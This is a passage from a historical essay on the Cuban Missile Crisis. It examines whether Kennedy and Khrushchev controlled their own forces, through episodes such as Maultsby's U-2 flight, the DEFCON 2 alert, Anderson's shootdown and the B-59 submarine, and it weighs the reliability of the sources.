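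In their 1999 revision of Allison's book, Allison and Philip Zelikow accept part of the criticism. Model II becomes a model of "organizational behavior". It starts from the capabilities that organisations create and leaders would otherwise lack, and it gives more room to organisational culture, meaning members' shared sense of how people like them should act. It keeps the claim that existing programmes limit what a leader can get at short notice. This describes the quarantine much better than the 1968 version did. Kennedy could have a blockade within days because the Navy had one ready, and Anderson's anger makes sense if he thought that civilians had no business in Flag Plot. But the revised claim is also weaker. The original claim, that a president could not substantially control his Navy, could be checked against the record. It is much harder to think of evidence that would count against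 the claim that organisations both enable and constrain leaders.

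## Which US military actions in October 1962 did no leader order?

Kennedy could follow the blockade because ships are slow and because he cared about it. He was not following missile tests in California or air sampling over the North Pole, and both continued during the crisis much as before. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, collected episodes of this kind in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to Katzenstein's *The Missiles of 1962* (2025), Sagan's archival research helped weaken the belief that human rationality had kept the crisis under control. The evidence ranges from cables sent at the time to a story that surfaced half a century later, and Washington was more involved in some of the episodes than is commonly believed.

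### A test launch from Vandenberg

After American forces went to DEFCON 3, the Air Force began putting nuclear warheads on intercontinental missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. One Atlas missile there was already waiting for a test flight later that week. Its crew left the test nose section in place and launched the missile at 4 a.m. on 26 October. Sagan, quoted in Michael Krepon's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), writes that political leaders in Washington gave no further order for the launch and did not know about it. Krepon adds that the surrounding missiles were receiving nine warheads.

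The test launch was routine, and it went ahead because nobody stopped it. Officials had approved it in advance, and apparently nothing required anyone to seek approval again once the crisis began. Krepon wonders whether the base commander failed to connect the test with the crisis or wanted to send the Kremlin a message. He offers no evidence that the commander meant to send a message, and the schedule is enough to explain the launch.

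Officials in Washington did delay a similar launch that week. A Thor-Delta rocket was due to leave Cape Canaveral in Florida on 24 October, on a course towards the Soviet Union. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, objected that this was "one of the most sensitive periods in the present situation", and the Pentagon postponed the launch. *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) includes the military aides' daily journals that record this exchange. It is a collection from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. An alert official could therefore stop a routine launch, but the rocket still went up three days later, on 27 October, probably the tensest day of the crisis.

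The Vandenberg launch is well established, but it is less clear what Moscow could have made of it. In *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, Wright (2015) argues that Soviet monitors would probably have noticed the arming of the missiles and could have taken the launch for the start of an attack. But as Krepon points out, the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in orbit in 1962. Bernstein mentions Soviet agents, and one near the base who had seen crews loading warheads and then a missile rising in the dark could have sent an alarming report. The launch was dangerous only if a Soviet observer detected it, and none of these writers identifies such an agent or offers any sign that Moscow noticed.

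### A U-2 over the Soviet Union

Soviet leaders certainly noticed Captain Charles Maultsby's flight. The United States monitored Soviet nuclear tests by flying planes near the North Pole to collect radioactive air, and these flights continued throughout October. Maultsby flew for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles and some of its U-2s. On 27 October he left Alaska on a planned eight-hour round trip. About halfway to the Pole, the northern lights dazzled him, and he had trouble fixing his position by the stars. At about the time he should have been landing, he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula, opposite Alaska.

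Dobbs found charts of the flight while researching his book on the crisis, and the National Security Archive (2008) published them with other records. They give this sequence, in Washington time:

- **4.00 a.m.** Maultsby takes off.
- **11.56 a.m.** Soviet MiG fighters take off from Pevek, on the northern coast of Chukotka, to intercept him.
- **12.29 p.m.** MiGs from Anadyr, further south, make another attempt.
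- **1.41 p.m.** McNamara learns that a U-2 is missing.
- **1.45 p.m.** McNamara telephones Kennedy.
- **1.47 p.m.** The Pentagon tells the State Department.
- **2.25 p.m.** Maultsby lands at Kotzebue, on the Alaskan coast, having run out of fuel and glided for nearly an hour.

For most of that time SAC knew more than the president did. Its staff could follow both the U-2 and the MiGs by listening to Soviet air defence communications. Because the eavesdropping was secret, they could not tell the pilot how they knew where he was. Navigators instead told him to turn left until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip, which would point him east towards home. The pilot's commander, Colonel John Des Portes, had not known that Maultsby was going to the Pole. Des Portes was busy with another U-2, missing over Cuba, when SAC headquarters telephoned to ask what he was doing with a plane over Russia.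 McNamara heard an hour and three-quarters after the intrusion began, too late for civilian leaders to intervene, because Maultsby had already left Soviet airspace.

Two American F-102 fighters had meanwhile taken off from Galena, Alaska, to guide Maultsby home and intercept the MiGs. The Air Force had armed them with nuclear air-to-air missiles under its DEFCON 3 procedures. According to Wright, the alert also let the pilots decide for themselves whether to fire. No one chose to send nuclear weapons to the edge of the Soviet Union to rescue a lost aircraft. This resulted from two procedures, one for arming the fighters and one for sending them up to meet intruders. Nobody had considered what would happen if both applied to a U-2 coming home from the wrong direction.

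Accounts of how McNamara reacted to the news show why the date of a source matters. In 1975 General David Burchinal recalled that McNamara had run out of a meeting with the Joint Chiefs, yelling that this meant war and that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow. There was no hotline until after the crisis. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* (the JCS are the Joint Chiefs of Staff) gives a calmer version that doesn't mention a hotline. In it McNamara says that General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, has just learned of a U-2 lost off Alaska, and that he must tell Rusk, the secretary of state, at once. He leaves at 1.41 and is back five minutes later. Someone made these notes by hand from transcripts in 1976 and left out a great deal, but their timing agrees with the Pentagon and White House records.

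McNamara then learned that a second U-2 had set off for the Pole after Maultsby's. He recalled it, cancelled all such flights and ordered an investigation.

Khrushchev complained about the U-2 flight on 28 October, in the same message in which he agreed to dismantle the missiles in Cuba. He wrote that the intruder could easily have been mistaken for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". The message proves that he knew about the flight within a day and wanted Kennedy to worry about it, but not that any Soviet commander had mistaken the plane for a bomber. Khrushchev had good reason to emphasize the danger, since he was backing down in the rest of the letter.

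Later writers disagree about what the MiGs did. Katzenstein writes that the U-2 was flying relatively low and that the Soviet pilots held their fire at the last moment. The National Security Archive says the pilots tried to shoot it down but couldn't. Soviet tracking data support the second account, which is also less comforting because it involves no restraint on the Soviet side.

The flight is otherwise well documented. A Vanity Fair extract from Dobbs's account lists his other sources as Maultsby's unpublished journals and interviews with U-2 pilots and SAC staff. The cause of the flight is less certain. A Pentagon message sent while Maultsby was still in the air gave gyroscope trouble as the cause. The Air Force had still not published its investigation 46 years later, and the official history of Maultsby's unit describes the flight as "100 per cent successful".

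### Who ordered DEFCON 2?

SAC went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October, the only time American forces did so in the Cold War. Wright says that the commanders of SAC and the Air Defense Command did this on their own authority, upsetting Kennedy's careful plan, and that Kennedy was reportedly furious. If Wright is right, this would be the most serious case in the crisis of a commander acting without the president's order.

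Documents show that Power, who commanded SAC, put DEFCON 2 into effect at the time the Chiefs had given him. On 22 October LeMay sent General Taylor a list of proposed measures that included a "maximum readiness posture" for SAC by noon the next day. The memorandum is in the first part of the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Taylor wrote "OK" next to most of the items, but he wrote that SAC should reach maximum readiness when the blockade took effect, a day later than LeMay wanted. On 23 October the Chiefs cabled SAC to begin preparing its forces at the hour set for the blockade. The Office of the Historian's notes for that day show that the Chiefs held this cable back until the government had published its quarantine proclamation.

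So he did not raise the alert by himself. These papers do not show whether Kennedy personally approved it. Gilpatric's notes of 21 October mention instructions for commanders, apparently as part of a discussion of whether to go to DEFCON 2 or 3, so at least one senior civilian knew the higher level was possible. Bernstein lists the alert among the errors in which neither Kennedy nor any of his top associates was really in control. That is too strong if it refers to the alert itself, since Taylor, a member of the ExComm, had set the hour for it.

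Power announced the alert over open communications instead of in code, so Soviet listeners could hear that SAC was one step from war. No one in Washington is known to have ordered him to announce it this way. Bernstein suggests that a wary government might have seen it as the prelude to a first strike. But LeMay had proposed the measures to deter the Soviet Union, and they could do that only if Moscow detected them, so Power may have thought he was serving the alert's purpose. In the terms used earlier, he used delegated authority in a way that the leader had not foreseen. Washington's orders dealt with which forces should be ready and when, and left Power free to choose how he communicated with his own command.

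The push for readiness also had an effect that Moscow could not have seen. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the Air Force was installing its first Minuteman missiles. By Sagan's account, crews and contractors hurried to get a few of them onto alert before the system was complete. The design required a second launch centre to agree before a missile could be launched, but only one centre was ready, so they improvised a way round that safeguard. Leaders wanted more missiles ready, and technicians met that demand by weakening a barrier to an unauthorised launch. They resolved a small version of the always/never dilemma in favour of "always". No one at Malmstrom tried to launch a missile, so the episode shows only a missing safeguard.

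### Kennedy and the Jupiter crews

Kennedy anticipated one dangerous routine. He feared that if he attacked Cuba and the Soviet Union responded by attacking the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, the missile crews would take this for the start of a general war and fire. On 20 October he told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, to have the Joint Chiefs send new orders forbidding the crews to fire in that case. Two days later, a few hours before his television address, he asked Nitze whether the Chiefs had sent them.

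History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* quotes the conversation. Nitze replied that, according to the Chiefs, the instructions were already out, but Kennedy asked for new ones anyway. Nitze said the Chiefs objected because a new order "compromises their standing instructions". He added that, according to them, a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO required immediate execution of the "EDP". Kennedy asked what that was, and Nitze told him it was the European Defense Plan, "which is nuclear war". Nitze insisted that nothing could go without a presidential order. Kennedy said he did not think they should accept the Chiefs' word on that, and told Nitze to issue the instructions again.

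Within an hour Taylor sent the NATO commander a message that no one was to fire the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy without specific authorisation from the president, even after an attack. The Americans who had custody of the warheads were to destroy or disable them if anyone tried. McNamara described the same order at a meeting with the Chiefs that began at 1.30 that afternoon, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 22*. He said another reason to destroy the warheads was that "our angry allies" might try to take them. He also said he wished the Soviet government would send its forces a similar message.

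The Chiefs questioned the need for a special order rather than refusing one. They thought the existing rule, which allowed no launch without the president, already covered the case, and they may have been right. Kennedy worried that a crew under attack would remember two instructions, to wait for the president and to treat a nuclear attack on NATO as immediate war, and would have only minutes to decide which applied. A special order for the situation he expected removed that doubt. Getting it took one awkward conversation, but he had to ask twice.

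The evidence is about as strong as any from 1962. The Miller Center's *Meeting of Berlin Group on Crisis Planning* lists a recording of the meeting, and notes from the Chiefs' side confirm the result. History News Network's description of Nitze as sullen and grudging is a writer's impression of a voice on a tape, and it should count for less than the words. No one attacked Turkey, so the order was never tested, and its text cannot show what a frightened crew would have done.

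The exchange shows that Kennedy was thinking on 22 October, before the public had heard of the crisis, about the chance that someone in the American system might launch missiles in error. Bernstein's criticism that the ExComm gave this almost no thought may be fair to the group, but it doesn't apply to the president. On 23 October, according to the aides' journals in the National Security Archive collection, Kennedy telephoned the Pentagon to forbid depth charge attacks on Soviet submarines, and after talking to McNamara allowed only "noise type" attacks with practice charges. This was a day before he raised his doubts about the submarine procedure with the ExComm. He knew that procedures existed for the missiles and the submarines. He took no similar step on polar U-2 flights, and probably had no idea that there were any that week.

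### The strike that LeMay opposed

Soviet officers in Cuba had used an anti-aircraft missile to shoot down the U-2 that was worrying Des Portes. In the familiar account, the Air Force had standing orders to destroy any missile site that fired on a U-2, and LeMay was preparing to carry them out when the White House told him to wait.

The notes on the Chiefs' meetings do not fit this well. On 23 October the Chiefs discussed what to do if they lost a U-2. They planned to keep flying once or twice a day until they lost another, then decide whether they could accept that rate of loss. They would attack only if they could not, and would then hit all the anti-aircraft sites. Later that morning Taylor returned from the White House with "somewhat different guidance", according to the Office of the Historian notes. The ExComm preferred a prompt strike on the site responsible, if Kennedy approved it.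 The civilians' plan would therefore have used force sooner than the Chiefs' plan, but on a smaller scale.

On October 27 Kennedy held back. At 6.30 that evening Taylor returned from the White House and asked the Chiefs whether they should take out a site. LeMay said no, because it would invite retaliation and "we have little to gain and a lot to lose." General Earle Wheeler, the head of the Army, agreed and feared that Khrushchev might fire one of the missiles in Cuba. Taylor protested that they had all recommended retaliation on the 23rd, and that if it was wise then, it was still wise now. The compiler of the Office of the Historian notes added that Taylor had misremembered the earlier meeting, which had taken place only four days before. Most of the testimony about October 1962 comes from men recalling events decades later.

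In the notes, LeMay opposes the strike, probably because he thought a raid on one site would carry the risks of an attack without the benefits. That same afternoon he had argued for a full air attack on Cuba on Sunday or Monday, followed by an invasion. The notes are selective and don't rule out that some squadron was getting ready earlier in the day, but they are much closer to the event than the story that he was eager to strike.

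Kennedy had kept this decision for himself, and no routine led the military to act without his approval. The Chiefs decided not to fly U-2s the next day. Later that night they chose to send an escorted C-97 transport aircraft to photograph Cuba from beyond the missiles' range.

### An order to launch from Okinawa?

Wright's account of a mistaken launch order on Okinawa is the most frightening story of the crisis, and it has the weakest support. According to Wright, 32 American Mace cruise missiles stood on the Japanese island, then under American occupation. Each carried a 1.1-megaton warhead, about 70 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Just before dawn on 28 October, the missiles' eight launch commanders received orders, with all the proper codes, to fire them all. At least one commander began to prepare. Captain William Bassett, the senior officer on duty, was suspicious, partly because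 no one had told him that American forces had gone to DEFCON 1. He stopped the launches and then established that someone had sent the order by mistake.

Wright says that the details need verifying, and other veterans of the missile units have denied that it happened. The story surfaced more than fifty years after the crisis. Most importantly, nobody has explained how a mistake could produce a complete set of valid launch codes, or who made the mistake. A real order of this kind should have left a trail of messages and led to an inquiry. Until evidence of that kind turns up, the story can't be used to show how often the system failed. Being listed with better-attested episodes doesn't make it more credible, particularly when the list is wrong about who authorised DEFCON 2.

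### Are such accidents normal?

Sagan used the missile crisis to test two theories about dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people work at safety. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways that no one planned and that operators cannot see in time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly to be stopped. Perrow called their accidents "normal" because they are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely. High reliability theorists studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. They concluded that a risky system can be made safe enough if leaders put safety first, crews train constantly, every important part has a backup and the organisation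 routinely learns from its mistakes.

A false alarm on 28 October fits Perrow's theory very well. Shortly before 9 a.m., radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile on its way from Cuba, due to hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, someone at the station was running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba just as a real satellite came over the horizon. Other radars that should have been able to check the sighting were not operating. The facility that normally told operators about passing satellites had been given other work because of the crisis, so they had no notice of this one. The air defence command, NORAD, learned that the alarm was false when nothing exploded in Florida. None of the failures was dangerous alone, and an emergency measure had caused one of them.

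Sagan opens his book with a false alarm. On the night of 25 October, a sentry at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the alarm against saboteurs across the region. At a base in Wisconsin, the bell for nuclear war rang by mistake. Pilots ran to their aircraft and were heading down the runway when an officer drove out to stop them. No account mentions a procedure that told him to do this. A safety device had very nearly sent armed aircraft into the air, which is evidence against the view that more safeguards always mean more safety.

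Katzenstein reports that Sagan found strong evidence for both theories, but sided with Perrow mainly because he found that organisations actively resisted learning from their mistakes. The Air Force's verdict on Maultsby's flight may be an example. The unit's history records a complete success, which left the unit with nothing to correct. But McNamara learned from the flight within the hour and grounded the programme. The resistance came from the organisation that would have had to admit the error, which is a good reason for someone outside it to investigate.

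Perrow's theory fits some of these cases better than others. The Vandenberg launch involved no hidden interaction or chain of failures. A test was on the schedule and no one took it off, as Allison's account of routines would predict. The remedy is for someone to review the calendar of launches and exercises when a crisis begins, as Johnson did for Cape Canaveral, and to consider the new date of any postponed launch. This would not have helped at Moorestown, where the trouble came from a combination of events that no one had considered. Maultsby's flight belongs partly in each group. A list of polar flights would have kept him on the ground, but only someone who had studied the alert rules and the rescue procedures together would have foreseen the nuclear-armed fighters.

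Sagan concludes that Kennedy did not "have unchallenged final control over U.S. nuclear weapons". The record supports this for the F-102s and probably for Malmstrom. Vandenberg is different because the missile launched there was unarmed. In that case, Kennedy lacked control over what his forces might appear to be doing.

### When no war followed

People can take a near miss as evidence that the world came close to disaster or that the safeguards worked, and they have read the January 1961 accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, both ways. A B-52 broke up in the air and dropped two nuclear bombs, one of which went through most of its arming sequence. Union of Concerned Scientists writers count six safety devices on that bomb, of which five failed, while Katzenstein counts four, of which three failed. On either count, a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Katzenstein allows that this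 might partly confirm high reliability theory, but he adds that the same kind of switch failed more than twenty times over the next twenty years.

That last fact is better evidence on this question than the accident itself. A near miss shows that some safeguards failed, but it is very weak evidence of how likely the remaining one was to hold, and the chance of disaster depends on that. Engineers can measure the reliability of a switch by testing it separately, but no one can do this for the last safeguards in Maultsby's case, which were the judgement of two fighter pilots and of whoever was reading the Soviet radar.

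The years of peace since then are also of little help in estimating the risk. Katzenstein cites the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate that the risk of a large nuclear war is about 0.35 per cent a year. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of eighty years without such a war would have been about 76 per cent. With a risk a tenth as large, it would have been 97 per cent. Eighty years without such a war would be likely in either case, so the record is little help in choosing between the two estimates. It does count against a risk ten times larger than Silver's, which would have made the chance only about 6 per cent. The risk certainly varies from year to year, and a few weeks like those of October 1962 may account for much of it.

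The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that several things must go wrong together before a weapon explodes or a missile flies by accident. In most known incidents, it says, only one or two did, so many of these incidents posed no serious risk by themselves. It also says that the more such incidents there are, the greater the chance that one will end in disaster. This is true if each new incident is as dangerous as the last. But a long list of incidents that all ended without disaster is also some reason to think that incidents of that kind usually do, and writers leave this out when they treat every close call as simply adding to the danger.

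The episodes of 1962 are better evidence about how much control leaders had than about how likely war was. The alert rules and the times of the telephone calls are enough to show that Kennedy did not control the F-102s. But the claim that the F-102s nearly started a war assumes that they would have met the MiGs, that an American pilot would have fired a nuclear missile over the Bering Strait, and that Khrushchev would have responded with military force.

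## Did Moscow control its own forces in Cuba?

By late October 1962 Khrushchev had about 42,000 troops in Cuba and four submarines nearby, and he could reach them only by coded messages across an ocean. Some of his orders were carried out as he intended. Soon after Kennedy's speech he told the Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, that ships which had not yet arrived should come home, and 16 turned round. Dobbs's *One Minute To Midnight* adds that Khrushchev let five ships that were nearly there carry on. One of them, the *Aleksandrovsk*, had nuclear warheads aboard. The merchant captains who were recalled could obey simply by sailing away, but the officers in Cuba and on the submarines had to interpret their orders with American aircraft overhead.

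### Missile sites built to a pattern

Khrushchev wanted to keep the missiles secret until November and then reveal them as an accomplished fact. His colleague Anastas Mikoyan doubted that this was possible. But according to *Soviet Actions and Reactions in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Garthoff, 1992), Marshal Biryuzov, the head of the Soviet missile forces, went to Cuba and reported that the missiles could be kept secret. A U-2 photographed the sites in mid-October.

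Allison's *Essence of Decision* attributes the lack of camouflage at the launch sites to habit. Soviet crews laid out the sites much as they did at home, where camouflage was not part of the job, and American photo interpreters knew that layout from pictures of the Soviet Union. The deployment plan also relied on standard units. The *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba*, written on 24 May 1962 by Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky and Chief of the General Staff Matvei Zakharov, proposed sending a division of five numbered missile regiments with eight launchers each.

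Khrushchev wanted secrecy and the crews' habits undermined it, so the missile sites are a better example of a routine defeating a leader's wishes than anything the US Navy did during the blockade. But habit was not the only cause. In Vandenbroeck's *When The Past Does Not Go Away*, the division's commander, Igor Statsenko, flies over Cuba in July and thinks there are not enough palm trees. An account of a general's private thoughts deserves some caution, but if there was little forest, even crews with better habits would have struggled to hide large missiles. Statsenko's own report of December 1962 criticises the General Staff's planning, as does a later one by Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads. The National Security Archive calls both reports an understated but pointed condemnation. However, Statsenko had reason to blame the planners, because the Americans had photographed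 his sites.

American intelligence missed much else. In mid-October it put Soviet troop numbers at less than a quarter of the true figure. It never identified the short-range cruise missiles, and Dobbs says analysts failed to recognise the warhead bunkers in their own photographs. The analysts may have found the missile sites so quickly because the sites matched a pattern they already knew.

### The shootdown of Major Anderson

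By 26 October the Soviet command in Cuba expected an air attack. Its commander, General Issa Pliyev, told Moscow by telegram that he had decided to use all available anti-aircraft forces if American aircraft struck Soviet sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which quotes Leonid Garbuz, the general who drafted the telegram, the decision took effect at once and Khrushchev and Malinovsky approved it afterwards. Station HYPO's blog account *Without a Warning* (2016) reports that the air defence commander put the whole radar network into full combat mode that night. No attack came, but in the morning Cuban gunners, on Castro's orders, began firing at low-flying reconnaissance planes.

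Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 entered Cuban airspace at 5 p.m. Moscow time (10 a.m. in Washington). In a command centre in Havana, Garbuz and Lieutenant General Stepan Grechko, who was in charge of air defence, tracked it for over an hour as "target 33". They wanted to shoot it down and decided to ask Pliyev for permission. According to HistoryNet, they telephoned his headquarters and an aide told them he was unavailable. Pliyev had kidney disease and may have been too ill to come to the phone. Meanwhile, Anderson flew over a cruise missile battery near the American naval base at Guantanamo and turned back towards the north coast with his film. Grechko gave the order to fire. Two missiles hit the aircraft at 6.20 p.m. Moscow time (11.20 a.m. in Washington), killing Anderson. About half an hour later, Soviet fighters took off to intercept Maultsby on the other side of the world.

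Klein writes on History.com that only the commanding general could authorise a launch. According to Garthoff, the air defences could fight only if the United States attacked Cuba. One unarmed aircraft taking photographs was not an attack, although men who had waited all night for bombers might well have seen it as preparation for one. Grechko and Garbuz, who were not hostile to their orders, asked permission, got no answer and, unable to reach the commanding general, used his authority themselves. Their decision falls somewhere between an unforeseen use of delegated authority and knowing disobedience.

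Khrushchev at first assumed that the Cubans had shot the plane down. *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (Ivanov and Malinovsky, 1962), dated 28 October, explained that a Soviet regiment had done it to keep the photographs out of American hands. By then, according to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (Dobrynin, 1962), Robert Kennedy had told the Soviet ambassador that the military wanted American planes to return fire.

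At four that afternoon, Malinovsky told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba had been emerging, and ordered him to begin dismantling the missiles (*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, 1962). Garthoff says that Malinovsky forbade any further combat but did not reprimand the officers responsible.

Malinovsky's telegram is unusually good evidence of decoupling, in Bouchard's sense, because it records what Moscow had been trying to achieve and how the shot had interfered with it. However, he criticised only the timing and did not say that anyone lacked the right to fire. Moscow had approved Pliyev's telegram the day before, which may have left its officers less sure of the limits than the standing orders suggest.

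### Could General Pliyev have used nuclear weapons?

Besides the missiles that could reach American cities, Pliyev had nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, revealed at a conference in Havana in January 1992 that these included warheads for the Luna, a short-range battlefield rocket. Garthoff counted nine such warheads. Gribkov also said that Pliyev had advance authority, known as predelegation, to fire them at an American landing force if he lost contact with Moscow. Garthoff reported this claim as fact that June.

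The historian Mark Kramer challenged the claim in 1993. He argued that it rested on Gribkov's memory, and that the documents pointed the other way. Gribkov's later account was more limited. He wrote that Khrushchev had given Pliyev permission orally in July, but that Malinovsky never signed a written order to that effect, which the General Staff had drafted in September. Two orders from the crisis itself have since become available:

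- **22 October.** Malinovsky tells Pliyev to prepare to repel a landing with all his forces except Statsenko's missiles and Beloborodov's warheads. Notes of the Presidium's meeting that night suggest that the leaders first thought of allowing tactical nuclear weapons against a landing, and then changed their minds.
- **27 October.** Malinovsky "categorically" confirms that Pliyev may not use nuclear weapons of any kind, including those for cruise missiles and Lunas, without Moscow's approval.

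Pliyev probably had conditional, spoken permission to use nuclear weapons in the summer, and the order of 22 October cancelled it. That would explain why Moscow had any authority to withdraw, and also why the second order *confirms* a ban, since whoever wrote it thought that one already existed. If so, Gribkov may be right about July, but Kramer is right that Pliyev was not free to start a nuclear war on his own authority while Kennedy was considering an invasion.

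It is uncertain whether Pliyev would have obeyed during an invasion. Malinovsky sent the second order on the afternoon of 27 October, Moscow time, and Pliyev's deputies shot down the U-2 that evening. They telephoned him first but did not wait for his answer. If American troops had been coming ashore and the radio link had been dead, obeying the telegram would have required officers with nuclear warheads to accept destruction without using them. Garthoff assumed that they would have used the weapons, partly because he believed they had permission, so his assumption is weaker than it looked in 1992.

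### What the submarine captains knew

The four submarines left the Kola peninsula in northern Russia on 1 October. Each carried 21 ordinary torpedoes and one with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They were bound for the Cuban port of Mariel. On 23 October Moscow ordered them to take up positions off the Bahamas instead.

Accounts disagree about when a captain could fire the nuclear torpedo. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (1997), Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who sailed on the *B-59*, quotes written instructions that allowed captains to use conventional weapons on the navy commander's order or in reply to an armed attack. The National Security Archive (2012) says that captains also had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, which would have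 let them fire without asking anyone. But Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, retell a story about Nikolai Shumkov, captain of another of the submarines, the *B-130*. He ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, and the officer in charge of the special weapon warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters.

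Submarine commanders would have had difficulty asking Moscow anyway. *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea*, by Aleksei Dubivko, who commanded the *B-36*, complains of "four-hour communication sessions", apparently one every four hours. He dared not miss any because each might bring the signal to start fighting. To exchange messages, the submarine had to rise to periscope depth, where American aircraft and ships could find it more easily. USSR Northern Fleet Headquarters reported in *About participation of submarines “B-4” “B-36” “B-59” “B-130”*, written in about December 1962, that orders arrived between several hours and a full day late. It blamed American jamming and damage to the submarines' antennas. When the *B-36* had to surface, its crew reported this 48 times before Moscow answered.

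Headquarters could also mislead a captain when its messages got through. It did not tell Dubivko that the *B-130*'s engines had failed, and it kept sending him positions for that submarine close to his own. One night his crew heard two sources of noise in the water. He took one for the *B-130* and let an American ship keep tracking him so that the other submarine could escape, but the *B-130* was far away. The delay gave two more ships time to arrive, and Dubivko could not shake off all three.

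On 24 October the State Department sent the Soviet Foreign Ministry a notice about the US Navy's signalling charges. The submarine captains later said they never received it, and Dobbs also says nobody passed it on. Slow radio traffic is not enough to explain this, because the *B-59* met the charges three days later, on the 27th, and the longest delay the Northern Fleet reported was one day. Either someone in Moscow failed to send the notice or the message was lost.

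### Savitsky and Arkhipov on the *B-59*

By the evening of 27 October, destroyers and aircraft with the carrier *Randolph* had surrounded the *B-59*. Its batteries were almost flat and only the emergency lights worked. It was 45 to 50°C in most compartments and up to 60°C by the engines. Carbon dioxide had built up, and the officers on duty were fainting. The destroyers dropped practice charges, under the procedure the ExComm had let stand. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, said it felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody beat it with a sledgehammer. According to the Northern Fleet's report, such blasts were impossible to distinguish from real depth bombs. John Peterson, an American officer who had helped drop the practice charges, acknowledged in 2002 that they might have sounded very different from below.

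Orlov recalls in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* that an explosion stronger than the others convinced the crew they were about to die. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. Furious, he shouted that the war might already have started and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to ready it. He then talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, controlled himself and decided to surface, so in this version the danger passed before the submarine came up.

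In his 1997 talk, Arkhipov placed the danger after the submarine surfaced. He said that aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, turned searchlights on it and fired their cannon. The captain might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or around it. "That is war," Arkhipov said. But the lights had blinded the captain, and by the time he could see and give orders, it was clear that the shots were passing alongside. Arkhipov did not say what he had done. He mentioned nuclear weapons only when quoting the headline of a newspaper article that he considered part of a plot to destroy the Soviet armed forces.

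Ryurik Ketov, who commanded the fourth submarine, the *B-4*, gave a third version in an interview that the National Security Archive (2022) describes. After surfacing, Savitsky thought the Americans were attacking. He ordered the crew to dive and prepare the nuclear torpedo, but the signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the tower. Arkhipov saw the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

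These accounts disagree about whether Savitsky gave the order underwater or on the surface, whether it reached the torpedo officer, and what stopped him. Both involve the same weapon, but Ketov's version, in which a frightened man shouts something during a minute or two of confusion, is much less alarming than Orlov's, in which a captain who has been under strain for hours summons an officer and gives him an order.

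None of the witnesses is ideal. Orlov was on board but not on the tower. Ketov was in another submarine, so he must have heard the story from others. Two more of Savitsky's officers, one in charge of a torpedo unit, also said he had called for the weapon, but they had not seen the exchange on the tower either. Arkhipov had seen it, but he wanted to protect the navy's reputation, so his silence about the nuclear torpedo isn't a denial. Burr and Blanton wrote in 2002 that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order, but Ketov, one of those commanders, said ten years later that Savitsky had. The Northern Fleet's report confirms Arkhipov's description of the surfacing, with 12 overflights and about 300 shots. It does not mention an order about the torpedo, but men accounting for themselves to Moscow were unlikely to volunteer that information.

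Savitsky probably called for the nuclear torpedo at some point that evening, but the evidence that the *B-59* nearly fired it is much weaker. The National Security Archive writes that he called for its "launch", but the detailed accounts by Orlov and Ketov describe an order to prepare it, and neither says that anyone armed or aimed it. Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, said in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" (quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers: Annihilation narrowly averted*). For that to be true, the torpedo officer would have had to obey without permission from headquarters, Savitsky would have had to go from preparing the weapon to firing it, and Washington would have had to respond with something close to general war. All three steps were possible, but nobody can say how likely they were together.

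Orlov thought that an accident was a greater danger than a deliberate unauthorised launch. Shumkov told his men on the *B-130* that he had no intention of using the nuclear torpedo and had given his order to impress the political officer. But *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005), which draws on interviews with eyewitnesses, concludes that such conditions might have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. Even if the captain of the *B-59* would never have fired, the submarine was dangerous because he could not tell a signal from an attack, and some of his instructions allowed him to use his nuclear torpedo if he was attacked.

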